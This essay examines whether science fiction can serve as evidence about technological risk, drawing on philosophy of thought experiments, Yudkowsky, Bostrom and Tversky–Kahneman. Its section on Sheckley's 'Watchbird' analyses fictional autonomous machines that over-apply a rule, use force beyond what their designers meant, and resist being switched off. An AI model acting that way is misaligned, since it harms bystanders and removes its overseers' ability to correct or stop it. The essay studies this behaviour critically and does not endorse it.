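# Speculative Fiction as Evidence About Technological Risk, and the Charge That It Is Unscientific

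## What is being claimed when a risk is called science fiction

When somebody warns that a new technology could do great harm, a common reply is that the warning is science fiction. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, gave that reply in July 2026: in an interview for Axios, *Nvidia CEO to Washington*, he told policymakers not to act on an imagined future of artificial intelligence "that is just not true — it's science fiction." People who warn about autonomous weapons hear the same thing. (An autonomous weapon is one that, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action.)

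People who call a risk science fiction can mean different things. They may mean that the event cannot happen, that it could happen but not in the way the warning describes, or that it is possible but too unlikely to worry about. Sometimes they mean only that the person giving the warning got the idea from a film, which is an objection to that person's reasons and doesn't show whether the event will happen.

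### The name of the genre

Speculative fiction means invented stories set in a world that differs from ours, often because it has a technology that does not yet exist. Science fiction is the kind that matters most for arguments about technological risk. In *Speculative Fiction*, an article in the Oxford Research Encyclopedia, Oziewicz (2017) distinguishes several ways writers and scholars have used the broader term. The American novelist Robert Heinlein coined it in 1941 for what he considered the better kind of science fiction, which is about how people act in a situation that science has created. Many readers and critics now use it for any fiction that departs from everyday reality, including ghost stories and fairy tales.

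Margaret Atwood, who wrote *The Handmaid's Tale*, uses "science fiction" for stories about things that cannot happen, such as a Martian invasion, and "speculative fiction" for stories about things that could happen but haven't yet. In her usage, calling a warning science fiction means that it describes something impossible. Most scholars don't use the term that way. Oziewicz objects that the standard academic definition, by the critic Darko Suvin, requires a story to center on a "novum" that is scientifically possible. *Science Fiction*, another entry in the same encyclopedia, describes a novum as a difference from reality as we know it, whose consequences the writer then works out.

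The science fiction novelist Kim Stanley Robinson uses the label even more broadly. His Scientific American essay, *What a Science Fiction Writer Knows about Predicting the Future*, calls the "singularity" "a prediction and therefore a science-fiction story." The singularity is the supposed moment when artificial intelligence outstrips human intelligence and takes over. By Robinson's standard, his own forecast at the end of the essay, that people will build a civilization in a stable relationship with the biosphere, is science fiction too. He might well agree, since he thinks all such prediction comes down to guessing, but a label that fits every forecast can't help anyone decide which ones to doubt.

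Calling a risk science fiction probably also gets some of its force from snobbery about the genre, which has nothing to do with risk. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *speculative fiction* records a sense of the term that people use to avoid the stigma they feel "science fiction" carries.

### A thriller, a campaign film and a planning exercise

Suppose a company flies four thousand delivery drones over a city. An intruder steals the digital key the company uses to sign software updates and sends the fleet a new program that makes the drones fly at people in the street.

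A novelist could turn this scenario into a thriller. A campaign group could film it to frighten legislators into passing a law on drones. The city's emergency office could write it up alongside more ordinary failures, such as a radio blackout or the company's bankruptcy, to find out whether the hospitals and the police would cope. All three would describe the same events, and a hostile listener could call any of them science fiction. But the novelist only needs to hold the reader's attention, so nobody can reasonably complain that the attack was improbable. The campaigners want their audience to act, so it is fair to ask them whether the danger is real and whether their law would reduce it.

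George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is a famous example of a story written to persuade. In his *Introduction to Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the historian Ben Pimlott says that the novel contains a kind of warning but is not prophecy. He considers inventions such as Newspeak, the official language that leaves no words for dissent, to be predictions only in the way that any polemic is one, because its writer warns that bad things will follow if nobody listens. That warning is conditional, and a writer who makes it hopes the bad things won't happen.

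The emergency office writes a scenario, a narrative of a possible future meant to inform decisions. The most careful official definition comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its *Glossary S* defines a scenario as a plausible description of how the future may develop, based on consistent assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change, and adds that scenarios are "neither predictions nor forecasts". The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) distinguishes scenarios from forecasts by likelihood. A forecast is the outcome its makers consider most likely, while a scenario has no likelihood attached. Business and government planners use the word in much the same way. *Defining scenario* (Spaniol and Rowland, 2019) reviews the definitions in the planning literature and finds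 that a scenario should be possible and plausible, take the form of a story about the future, and belong to a set of alternatives. By that last condition, the drone attack counts as a scenario only when it is presented alongside the blackout and the bankruptcy.

An author can also offer a scenario as a forecast, by saying how likely it is or when it will happen, and it must then be judged as one. The name "scenario" is respectable but guarantees very little. Fildes (2022), in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*, complains that it is still unclear whether scenarios offer more than plausible stories, and that the people who build them still neglect forecasting.

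Real works also mix these purposes. In Varis, Kraatila and colleagues' *What, How, Where, and Why is Speculation?*, a published exchange among four researchers, Elise Kraatila points out that much climate fiction gets its effect because readers take it as both an urgent warning and emotionally charged play. The author's purpose is therefore a poor guide to what a reader may conclude, and it is more useful to ask what somebody is citing the story for.

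### Could happen, would happen this way, will probably happen

A possibility claim is a claim that an event could happen, for example, that a fleet of delivery drones could be used to attack the people below it. One workable route is enough to make the claim true. The drone story can help by giving the idea to someone who had never considered it. Whether the drones are heavy and fast enough to hurt anyone has to be checked against the manufacturer's data, and if the novelist got that wrong, the story doesn't help.

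A mechanism claim is the claim that one thing would lead to another by a stated route. In the story, the thief gets the key, the drones accept the program, and the program sends them at people. An engineer can check each step, including whether one key signs updates for the whole fleet and whether an update can switch off the sensors that keep a drone from flying into a washing line. If those sensors run on a separate chip that no update reaches, the mechanism claim is false as written. The possibility claim may still be true, because a dishonest technician could swap the chips by hand in the depot.

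A probability claim is a claim about how likely an event is, with or without a date. An example with a date is "There is a one in fifty chance that somebody does this to a city before 2035." An undated claim, such as "Sooner or later somebody probably will," is much harder to prove wrong because there is no year by which the event must have happened. To judge either claim, you would want to know how many such fleets there are, how often thieves get hold of signing keys, and how many people would want to use a fleet this way. The thriller contains none of that information, and its author could have written the same book whether the true chance was one in fifty or one in a million.

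Small details determine which debate the story belongs to. The hijacked fleet is an autonomous weapon if the intruder's program lets each drone pick out its own victims by camera, but not if the intruder steers each drone into a person he has chosen, even though the harm is the same. Someone who cites the story in favour of a treaty on autonomous weapons therefore needs the version in which the drones choose the victims.

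Orwell had to make distinctions of this sort within days of publishing *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, when he rejected a dated probability claim about the society it describes but kept a possibility claim. The novel went on sale in London on 8 June 1949. Some reviewers thought Orwell was predicting that something like it would happen in the West within forty years, and on 15 June he corrected them in a statement issued through his publisher. *Rereading Nineteen Eighty-Four in 1984* (O'Flinn, 1984) reprints the statement, together with a letter Orwell wrote the next day to an official of the American car workers' union. In the letter he wrote that he did not believe such a society "necessarily *will* arrive", only "that something resembling it *could* arrive."

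In the press statement, Orwell also claims that the world is moving in this direction because socialist and capitalist countries alike are under pressure to prepare for total war with the Soviet Union, with atomic weapons. This is a mechanism claim, and it hints at an undated probability claim. O'Flinn, a Marxist critic, disputes the mechanism. The reader of the novel never learns how the factories run or whether there are trade unions, and O'Flinn argues that Orwell has left out the very people who might have stopped the Party. He rejects the defence that the book is only about what *could* happen, and his logic is right whatever one thinks of his politics. A writer who explains how a disaster would come about can be wrong about the explanation, even when claiming only that the disaster could happen.

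### Authors who say they are not predicting

Orwell was unusual mainly in the trouble he took. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *Prediction*, the most widespread false belief about science fiction is that it is a literature of prediction, and very few of its writers have ever claimed this. The main exception it gives is Hugo Gernsback, the early magazine editor, who wanted an accurate picture of the future but mostly failed to get one from his contributors. Liu (2026), in *Why Science Fiction Can't Predict the Future*, thinks that rather more authors than this enjoy the role of prophet, enough to keep the popular belief alive.

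Ursula K. Le Guin made the best-known denial that science fiction predicts the future. "Science fiction is not predictive; it is descriptive," she wrote in the 1976 introduction to *The Left Hand of Darkness*, her novel about a planet of androgynous people. She was observing that humans already are androgynous in certain moods and weathers, not announcing that they would be in a thousand years. She was just as unimpressed by stories that extend a present trend. She compared the method to feeding mice huge doses of a food additive to learn what small doses do to people, which she said nearly always gives the answer cancer. The novelist Harlan Ellison was blunter. In a 1982 article that Locus quotes, he called writers "merely paid liars" who know no more than anyone else.

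In these denials, the writers refuse only to make probability claims. Le Guin invites her readers to treat the novel as a thought experiment, in which the author says "let's say this or that is such and so" and sees what happens. Working out what follows from a starting point is at least close to making a mechanism claim. Robinson, in Scientific American, contrasts the futurist, who charges $10,000 to say what is going to happen, with the novelist, who charges $10 and says only "This could happen", which is a possibility claim.

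Readers can learn about a risk from a novel even if its author denies predicting anything. Her denial means only that nobody can fairly accuse her of breaking a promise. Economic historians learn from grocers' accounts, though the grocers didn't keep them for that purpose. If the drone thriller's author insists that it is really about loneliness, the delivery company's head of security can still notice that one key controls the whole fleet in the story and check whether that is true of her own. If the author had instead sworn that the attack was coming, the head of security would still have had to check, because the author's certainty is not evidence about the company's keys.

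### Evidence

We therefore need to ask whether the story is evidence, and for which claim. Evidence is anything that should change how likely we think a claim is, even if it isn't proof and didn't come from a laboratory.

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the evidence turns up when a claim is true than when it is false. Take the claim that somebody will use a delivery fleet to attack a city within ten years. If the police raid a gang and find stolen signing keys and a map of the city centre, that is strong evidence for the claim, because such finds would be much more common if an attack were coming than if none were. If an audit shows that every fleet needs two keys, held by different people in different buildings, that is evidence against it. If a thriller about such an attack becomes a bestseller, that should barely change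 our estimate. Publishers like thrillers and would have printed this one whether or not an attack was coming, so its success is about equally likely either way.

The ratio is specific to each claim, so the same thriller may be stronger evidence for a different one. If its author used to design drones and worked out the details carefully, a reader who had thought such an attack impossible has some reason to reconsider, because a method that stands up to an expert's scrutiny is easier to write if a workable one exists. Most of that evidence comes from the author's expertise. The SF Encyclopedia similarly attributes science fiction's successes to good research.

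People can make two opposite mistakes here. One is to believe in a risk because a story made it vivid. Someone who has just finished a thriller about a drone attack might hear a drone overhead and feel that a real attack is only a matter of time. This is called generalizing from fictional evidence, which means treating events in stories as if they were observed cases and using them to predict what will happen.

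The other is to dismiss a risk because a story once described it. The company's engineer tells the city council that one key does sign every update, and a councillor dismisses the warning because she has seen the same thing in a film. But the film gives no reason either to expect the attack or to rule it out, so the ratio is still about one. The councillor would have a point if the engineer had no evidence except the film. Even then, discarding that evidence would only return the council to the estimate it had before anybody mentioned the film, based on whatever it knew about keys, drones and thieves. That estimate may be well above zero.

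## What an invented story can show: the philosophical arguments

The attack in the drone thriller never took place, so the thriller contains no observations. Those who argue that people can still learn about the world from such fiction usually begin by pointing out that philosophers and physicists reason from invented cases all the time.

### Stories and thought experiments

In a thought experiment, someone describes an imaginary case, works out what would be true in it, and uses the answer to judge a general claim. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson asked her readers to imagine lying in a hospital bed, linked for nine months to a comatose violinist who would die if disconnected. She used the case to distinguish the right to life from the right to whatever one needs to stay alive. Nobody thinks the violinist's nonexistence is a good reply, so a critic who rejects a novel merely because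 its events never happened would have to reject Thomson's argument too. Vidmar, in *Thought Experiments, Hypotheses, and Cognitive Dimension of Literary Fiction*, thinks the comparison suits science fiction better than realist novels, because science fiction readers know that they are imagining something nobody has yet done.

The comparison works especially well for possibility claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thought Experiments* describes a proposal to sort all thought experiments into "necessity refuters" and "possibility refuters". A necessity refuter is a case in which something supposedly necessary does not hold. The belief that a delivery fleet could never attack the people below it is a claim of necessity, and the drone thriller refutes it if the method in the story would work.

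Einstein imagined two flashes of light at opposite ends of a moving train. They reach a person standing beside the track, halfway between them, at the same moment, and she correctly concludes that they happened at the same time. A passenger in the middle of the train is moving towards one flash and away from the other, so one reaches her first. Since light travels at the same speed for everybody, she correctly concludes that they happened at different times. In *The Forever War*, Wiltsche (2019) compares this thought experiment with Joe Haldeman's novel of the same name, also about relativity, in which soldiers travel so fast that centuries pass on Earth during a few months of service. He argues that the train helps people understand the physics, while the novel helps them understand what it would mean to live with its effects. He doesn't think readers of science fiction typically learn new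 facts about the physical world from it. Haldeman took his physics from Einstein, so if Einstein had been wrong about light, the novel would have been wrong about what happens to the soldiers.

### What length and feeling add

De Smedt and De Cruz (2015), in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction*, argue that a novel can do things a short thought experiment can't. They say both depend on people's ability to imagine what will happen, what might have happened and how things look to somebody else. Brain-imaging studies suggest that people use much the same parts of the brain for this as for remembering their own past. A philosopher calls on this ability by asking whether you would plug yourself into a machine that gave you nothing but pleasant experiences, and Philip K. Dick does so by describing an America that lost the Second World War.

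People are rather bad at imagining the future unaided. They picture the near future in concrete detail but with little imagination. They are more inventive about the distant future but ignore the circumstances surrounding an event, and so overestimate how good or bad it would be. De Smedt and De Cruz think a novelist can be both detailed and inventive. Their example is also *The Forever War*, whose soldiers come home from each tour of duty to find that medicine, sexual customs and even the language have changed, as have food prices, which few people who had learned only the physics would think of.

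Readers also become absorbed in a story and feel for the people in it, which psychologists call transportation. In the trolley problem, you can divert a runaway train from a track where it will kill five people to one where it will kill one. Most people say they would, and feel little about it. In an episode of the TV series *Battlestar Galactica*, the last humans are fleeing from machines that find their fleet again every 33 minutes. Their leaders suspect that one ship is giving away their position, and they destroy it with 1,345 passengers thought to be aboard. The pursuit stops, which saves 47,973 people. The decision saves far more people for each person killed than diverting the train does, but the president keeps a piece of paper on her desk with the ship's name on it. De Smedt and De Cruz argue that people sometimes have to care about a situation to appreciate the consequences of a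 choice.

They add that fiction makes people less anxious to reach a conclusion. A philosopher writing a paper has to take a side, but a reader of Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* can see what a libertarian society on the Moon would look like without having to accept or reject libertarianism.

This is a good argument that novels bring to mind consequences that a three-sentence example leaves out, but it doesn't show that those consequences are real. De Smedt and De Cruz credit Heinlein with "presenting in detail how an anarchist society could function." His Moon has no laws, and when somebody commits a murder, the victim's friends kill the murderer. A character says this doesn't happen often, but Heinlein decided how often it happened. He also settled his Moon with convicts who had all started with nothing, so the colonists never argue about fortunes that somebody's ancestors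 stole. The interviews at the end of the paper add little support. The interviewees agree that fiction has a philosophical value that journal articles lack, but they are all philosophers who had already chosen to write fiction.

### Samples and narrative evidence

The philosopher Catherine Elgin has another explanation of how a false description can teach us something true. A tailor's swatch is a sample of a cloth's colour and pattern, but not of its size or shape. In her terms, the swatch "exemplifies" the colour and pattern, meaning that it has them and draws attention to them. Likewise, a scientific model can be false in many respects and still give insight into the features it shares with its subject. *Thought Experiments, Fictions, and Irrelevant Details* (Borstner and Todorović, 2025) explains how she extends this to literature: a novelist, like an experimenter, isolates some features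 of life and arranges the circumstances so that a pattern stands out.

But we trust a swatch because it was cut from the cloth. The drone thriller is invented, so we need some other reason to think that real fleets have the feature it displays. Scientists who use models have routines for finding such reasons. Gregory Currie, in *Papers on learning from fiction*, similarly advises against treating fiction as a kind of modelling, because models and fictions belong to larger patterns of activity with different institutions.

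In *Storylistening* (2021), Sarah Dillon, a literary scholar, and Claire Craig, a former director of the British Government Office for Science, argue that governments should gather evidence from stories systematically and weigh it alongside scientific and other evidence. Stories, they say, can offer new points of view, help create and hold together collective identities, serve as models of part of the world, and help people anticipate the future. These uses need different amounts of checking. If half a city has read the drone thriller, its popularity alone is fairly direct evidence of what residents have on their minds, and an official who has to explain the drones to them should know about it. But an official who wants to use the thriller as a model of the fleet has to ask the engineers whether it is a good one.

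### Is a story worth more than its argument?

The philosopher of science John Norton, quoted by Borstner and Todorović, holds that thought experiments are "merely picturesque arguments". On his view, the picture may help us follow the argument, but it gives us no extra reason to believe the conclusion. If Norton is right, a novel supports a claim about the world only as well as the argument a reader can extract from it.

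Other philosophers reply that rewriting a thought experiment as an argument loses something, because people who follow a story build a mental model of the situation partly from knowledge they have never put into words. Vidmar describes how David Davies uses this idea to answer the complaint that novels supply only hypotheses, which someone must then test. Davies thinks some of the testing happens during reading, because readers notice when characters behave as real people wouldn't. On this view, "reliability in the reader" matters more than reliability in the author.

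That seems right about jealousy or ambition, which most adults know something about, but much less convincing about new technology. Readers of the drone thriller can tell whether the thief's quarrel with his brother is believable, but hardly any of them know how delivery companies sign their software updates. On that subject the story can only be as good as its stated reasons, so Norton's standard is the right one for arguments about technological risk, even if he is wrong about thought experiments in general.

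Meeting his standard means rewriting the story as premises and a conclusion. Uckelman (2024), in *Fiction Writing as Philosophical Methodology*, thinks a well-made plot is already close to an argument, because each action has to follow from motives and facts the writer has given earlier. For example, Gandalf, the wizard in *The Lord of the Rings*, can't first appear just when he is needed to fight a monster. *Novels as Arguments* (2010) points out that causes connect the events of a novel, whereas logic connects the statements of an argument, so somebody has to supply the statements. This is not much of an obstacle for mechanism claims, which are about causes anyway.

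### Details that may mislead

Borstner and Todorović object to the richness of detail that De Smedt and De Cruz admire. A laboratory scientist removes everything that might disturb the result, and a philosopher who invents a thought experiment tries to do the same, but a novelist puts such details back in. Judgments about even bare thought experiments are easily swayed. Professional philosophers, for example, judge trolley cases differently depending on the order in which they read them. A novel has many more details that could sway a reader for no good reason, and there is experimental evidence that readers check what they read in fiction less carefully.

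One of Borstner and Todorović's examples is Le Guin's satire *A Modest Proposal: Vegempathy*. Le Guin describes in horrible detail how people uproot, chop, boil and chew living plants, and invites the reader to conclude that vegetarians are no better than anyone else. Borstner and Todorović remove the detail, which obscures the argument, and ask what would follow if plants really could suffer. Farm animals eat far more plants than people would need if they ate plants directly. The argument therefore fails, because someone who wanted to spare plants would still have a reason to avoid meat.

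The bare version of a case isn't automatically the fair one, though. De Smedt and De Cruz reply that if small details change our judgement, some of them may deserve to, and they recommend comparing the bare case with the elaborate one to see what the difference is. *Battlestar Galactica* shows why this comparison is needed. In the original script, the pilots could see people inside the ship they were about to destroy. That detail matters morally, but the television network objected to it, so viewers saw only some ambiguous movement behind the portholes.

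Borstner and Todorović are pessimistic about extracting arguments from stories. They worry that whoever decides which details are relevant will tend to keep the ones that support what he already believes. A reviewer of their paper added that a reader who can tell which details matter already knows what the story was supposed to teach, "so why bother?" Both worries are more serious in ethics than in engineering. We can test whether a detail matters to a claim about a mechanism by changing it and asking whether the outcome would still follow. The theft would still follow without the thief's quarrel with his brother, but not without the single signing key. The story can also be useful to a reader who knows how to check the company's keys but hasn't thought of doing so.

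### The author decides what happens

A real experiment can surprise the person who runs it, whereas an author can write whatever ending she likes. The Swiss playwright Friedrich Dürrenmatt was frank about this. In his play *The Physicists*, a scientist fakes madness and hides in a sanatorium so that nobody can turn his theory into weapons, but the director of the sanatorium has been secretly copying his papers and uses them to take over the world. Huemer, in *Power and Limits of a Picture*, quotes one of the rules that Dürrenmatt printed with the play: a story is complete "when it has taken its worst possible turn." An author who follows that rule will end with a catastrophe whether or not catastrophes are common, so the ending says nothing about how such secrets usually turn out. (Good-story bias, the tendency to find such endings more probable than dull ones, makes this worse.)

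Uckelman answers a related complaint, that authors don't justify their starting assumptions. She says we can learn what would follow from an assumption even if it is false, and that what we learn about people's reactions in an invented world applies to ours because human nature is the same in both. This is a fair defence of the assumptions, but it doesn't justify an ending that doesn't follow from them.

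A general form for thought experiments, which she takes from the philosopher Sören Häggqvist, shows where the trouble lies:

1. Situation C is possible.
2. If theory T is true, then W would be true in situation C.
3. But in situation C, W would be false.
4. So theory T is false.

Uckelman reasonably says that most stories aren't meant to refute anything, but people who cite a story in an argument about risk are usually trying to refute something. T is somebody's assurance that a system is safe, and W is the harmless outcome that the assurance promises. The refutation then depends on the third line. Einstein invented his train, but he couldn't choose when the light arrived, and anyone who accepts his assumptions can work it out. An author can make the third line true in her story just by writing it down. To check whether the rest of the story supports that line, we can stop reading before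 the disaster and ask whether a careful reader could have predicted it from the story so far.

### "Watchbird" as an argument

Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird* (*Galaxy*, February 1953) gives readers enough information to try this. In the story, scientists have found that most murderers give off unusual brain waves and gland secretions when they are about to kill. Seven American manufacturers build flying machines, called watchbirds, that detect these signs and knock the attacker down with an electric shock. The watchbirds are autonomous weapons because they pick their own targets, although everyone involved thinks of them as a way to save lives.

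Because some murderers give no signs, a watchbird that relied on the signs alone would stop only an estimated seventy per cent of murders, so the manufacturers add circuits that let it learn. Macintyre, the chief engineer at one of the companies, lists five conditions built into the machine: its purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder; murder is an act of violence by one living organism against another that consists of "breaking, mangling, maltreating or otherwise stopping the functions of a living organism"; most murderers show the signs; some don't; and the machine can detect those others by using the definition. Macintyre considers this foolproof.

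Violent crime halves, then halves again. Then a watchbird knocks out a man at work in a slaughterhouse. Others stop an execution, a hunter and hundreds of fishermen, and each machine instantly sends what it has learned to all the rest. When the manufacturers begin switching watchbirds off, the remaining ones conclude that they are living organisms too and stop coming in for repairs. One drives a surgeon away from the operating table, and the patient dies. They guard parked cars, radios and fields of grain, and famine begins. The government commissions faster, better armoured machines, called Hawks, to hunt them down. In the last lines, a Hawk discovers other kinds of living organism to kill.

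Without the people and the incidents, the argument looks like this:

1. Engineers can build a flying machine that recognizes most people who are about to commit murder and stops them by force. (Stipulated.)
2. Because some murderers show no signs, the engineers also have the machine stop any act that fits a written definition of murder. (Stipulated here. For a real machine, its designers could tell us whether they had done anything similar.)
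3. The definition covers acts that the engineers don't want to stop. (Checkable by reading the definition.)
4. The machine has nothing except the definition to tell it what the engineers want. (Stipulated here, and checkable for a real machine by testing it.)
5. Each machine passes on what it learns to all the others, and nobody reviews it first. (Stipulated here, and checkable from the design.)
6. Nobody can switch the machines off from a distance. (Stipulated here, and checkable from the design.)
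7. The machines come to treat themselves as living organisms and resist anyone who tries to switch them off. (Stipulated.)
8. So machines throughout the country will use force against people whose acts the engineers consider harmless or necessary, and the engineers will be unable to stop them quickly.

Sheckley justifies the third premise, so readers don't have to take his word for it. A steer is a living organism, and so is the man who kills it, so the definition covered slaughterhouses from the day Macintyre's colleagues wrote it. The fault didn't show at first because the watchbirds were mostly going by brain waves, and a man who kills cattle for a living presumably doesn't have a murderer's. Once they began to go by the definition instead, they were bound to attack him. A reader who stopped at Macintyre's list could have predicted the cases of the slaughterhouse man, the hunter and the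 surgeon. In Häggqvist's form, T is Macintyre's assurance that the conditions are foolproof, and W is the slaughterhouse man finishing his shift in peace.

The same reader would probably not have predicted the seventh premise. Sheckley's explanation is weak: the watchbirds carry on most of the functions of living things, and nobody had told them they weren't alive. The premise also creates a problem in the plot. If a watchbird is a living organism, then one that electrocutes a farmer has committed murder by its own definition, and the others should go after it. Sheckley mentions a provision for killing a murderer when everything else has failed, which perhaps allows the electrocution, but it isn't one of Macintyre's five conditions.

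The severity of the conclusion depends largely on that weak seventh premise. Under it, the country has to wait for the watchbirds to wear out, which Macintyre expects to take six months to a year. Without it, the emergency would last only about a week, because the watchbirds return to the factory weekly for a checkup, where the engineers can turn them off one at a time. Some people would still die and a great many would be furious, but most of the famine would be avoided, and there would be no reason to build the Hawks.

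The fourth premise is the first to test in a real machine. "We figured the watchbirds would think as we do," Macintyre says afterwards. Engineers could find out whether a real one did by showing it a butcher, a surgeon and an angler before giving it any means of shocking them. If it left all three alone, a critic could fairly say that the argument did not apply to those cases. If it tried to stop the surgeon, the critic could not dismiss the result by pointing out that it resembled a story from 1953.

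Even the characters disagree about the moral. Gelsen, the manufacturer who employs Macintyre, concludes that people can't cure human problems by mechanical means. Macintyre concludes that they should have qualified the conditions. Sheckley seems to prefer Gelsen's view, but the events fit Macintyre's at least as well, and one invented failure can't establish a rule about every machine. Gelsen also objected at the start that machines should not make decisions that are "rightfully Man's". This moral objection would apply equally to a watchbird that never made a mistake, so the disaster doesn't support it.

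Without the plot, two claims remain. The possibility claim is that a machine can do great harm even when no part of it is broken and nobody is misusing it. The mechanism claim is that the harm occurs because the machine enforces a written rule that covers more than its writers meant, has no other source of information about what they meant, and acts before anyone can correct it. The mechanism claim holds for a particular machine only if premises two to six, or close equivalents, are true of it. The story supports no claim about how likely any of this is. The closest it comes is Sheckley's invented estimate that watchbirds without learning circuits would stop seventy per cent of murders.

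## Why a story says little about how likely a risk is

Readers know that Sheckley made up his seventy per cent. Most stories don't give a number, but readers still form an impression of how likely the events were, and that impression is harder to correct than a number because nobody has stated it.

### Invented and selected

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has long warned about advanced AI, noticed that more than half the time people responded to the subject with *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. He explains what is wrong with this in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007). The discussion site LessWrong traces the fallacy's name to a talk he gave in 2003 and describes a story's contents as statements "invented and selected for the purpose of writing fiction."

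To estimate how often the theft of a signing key leads to an attack, you could collect fifty thefts and count the attacks. If the police kept only the files on thefts that ended badly, your sample would be poor, but the thefts would at least be real. Fifty thrillers about stolen keys would be much worse, because the thefts are invented and publishers chose the plots for readers to enjoy. It is hard to build a thriller around a thief who takes a key and then loses his nerve, so nearly all fifty thefts would lead to an attack, and your count would reflect what publishers choose to print.

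Yudkowsky adds that a novelist can't express uncertainty the way a forecaster can. In his parody of the attempt, a hero creeps into an alien spacecraft carrying a weapon that has a 30 per cent probability of being a titanium sword, 20 per cent of being a crowbar and 45 per cent of being a black disc from Stonehenge. A novelist has to choose one, even if she has no idea which is most likely, and make the same kind of choice about everything else in the plot.

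People argue from films as if the events had happened somewhere else, though hardly anybody treats a film as a prediction. Yudkowsky points out that people who had seen the *Terminator* films didn't hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the date of the nuclear war in the story. Yet when someone asks "But didn't that lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*?", it sounds to him just like a question about a real historical event, such as the fall of a medieval Italian city.

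Yudkowsky once caught himself treating a fictional character as a real example. Somebody had cited a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as a reason to doubt that connecting brains to computers would make people much more intelligent. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, and then realized that the character did not exist. He could properly have said that Vinge wrote the character that way, perhaps because Vinge expected such people to be like that or because the plot needed it. This is a fact about Vinge, and it deserves as much weight as his opinion on the subject.

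### Where the discussion starts

A film can mislead people about the future even when they remember that it is fiction. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like the film *2001* or like the film *A.I.*, and either answer leaves out almost every possible future. He describes the problem in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. It takes about ten bits to pick out one future from a thousand equally likely ones, and only a few more to become nearly sure of it. Most of the bits are therefore needed to find a possibility that deserves attention. Someone who begins by asking whether machines will keep us in capsules, as they do in *The Matrix*, has picked out a possibility without that information.

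The film also influences which questions people ask next. People who start from *The Matrix* ask who would win a war between humans and machines, and tend not to ask what other kinds of machine mind engineers might build. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe two habits that could produce this effect. People often judge how plausible a development is by how easily a scenario comes to mind. They also often estimate a number by starting from whatever figure is available and adjusting it. These habits usually work well, but they lead to predictable errors.

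Starting with a film can also lead people to dismiss a risk. Yudkowsky remarks that anyone who wanted to corrupt the debate about AI could do well by having everyone first refute *The Terminator*. Even an excellent refutation would address only one film, but the audience might believe it had addressed the danger of AI.

Yudkowsky's evidence about the effect of films is mostly anecdotal, and I think his advice to keep them out of the discussion altogether goes too far.

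A city council that has never thought about an attack is better off with the drone thriller than with nothing, as long as it also asks what else could go wrong. Planners who insist that a scenario come with alternatives are guarding against the same mistake.

### Futures that make good stories

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about disasters that would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In it he describes another way fiction might distort people's estimates, which he calls good-story bias. If television, films and novels shape our sense of which futures are realistic, he argues, we will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because they seem more familiar. Hardly anyone has seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no successor, because it wouldn't be entertaining. Bostrom thinks such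 an extinction may nevertheless be much more probable than human heroes defeating an army of robots.

Bostrom advises anyone who suspects this bias to raise their estimates of boring possibilities and lower their estimates of dramatic ones. He thought this might increase the estimated total risk of such disasters, because people had been rejecting the boring ones as far-fetched. His advice therefore does not necessarily support people who dismiss warnings as science fiction, though they may like the part about dramatic possibilities. In the drone city, the emergency office might slightly lower its estimate of the attack's likelihood and give more attention to the possibility that the company goes bankrupt, leaving nobody to maintain four thousand ageing machines.

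Drama can distract writers too. According to the SF Encyclopedia, early science fiction writers were so preoccupied with the dramatic possibilities of robots that they hardly noticed the computer.

Bostrom offered the bias as a supposition, and he admitted that the data on how people misjudge risk were ambiguous. Many researchers believed that the public overestimates heavily publicized dangers such as plane crashes, but one study found that the available data were consistent with people estimating risks more or less rationally. Bostrom also didn't say how large the correction should be. In any case, the correction applies to hunches, so if the city's engineers have estimated a one in fifty chance by counting keys and thefts, they have no reason to lower it because the attack would make a good film.

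### Why detail is persuasive

A novelist makes an event believable by giving it causes and motives. Each one makes the whole story less probable, because more things have to be true. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge the longer story more probable, an error they called the conjunction fallacy.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known experiment describes a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she was deeply concerned with discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

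The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. To check, Tversky and Kahneman had a new group rate the probability of each statement separately on a nine-point scale, and 82 per cent still rated the feminist bank teller higher. Among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 per cent did so on the same kind of scale.

Two of their other experiments are closer to arguments about risk. In April 1982 they asked 245 undergraduates to estimate the chance of a disaster in 1983. Half were asked about a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than a thousand people, and their average estimate was 2.2 per cent. The other half were asked about an earthquake in California that would cause such a flood, and their average was 3.1 per cent. That July, they put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul,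 most of them professional analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 per cent. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations at 0.47 per cent.

Nobody in Istanbul saw both statements. *Conjunction Fallacy*, another essay by Yudkowsky, points out that the first group therefore can't have taken its question to mean a suspension without an invasion. But the experiment doesn't show which group was further from the truth. The people who estimated only the suspension may have forgotten about Poland, a relevant possibility that the longer version brought to the other group's attention. Tversky and Kahneman say that scenarios are useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them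 as the main way of assessing probability. They also say they designed their problems to produce errors, so the percentages don't measure how often people make such errors in ordinary life.

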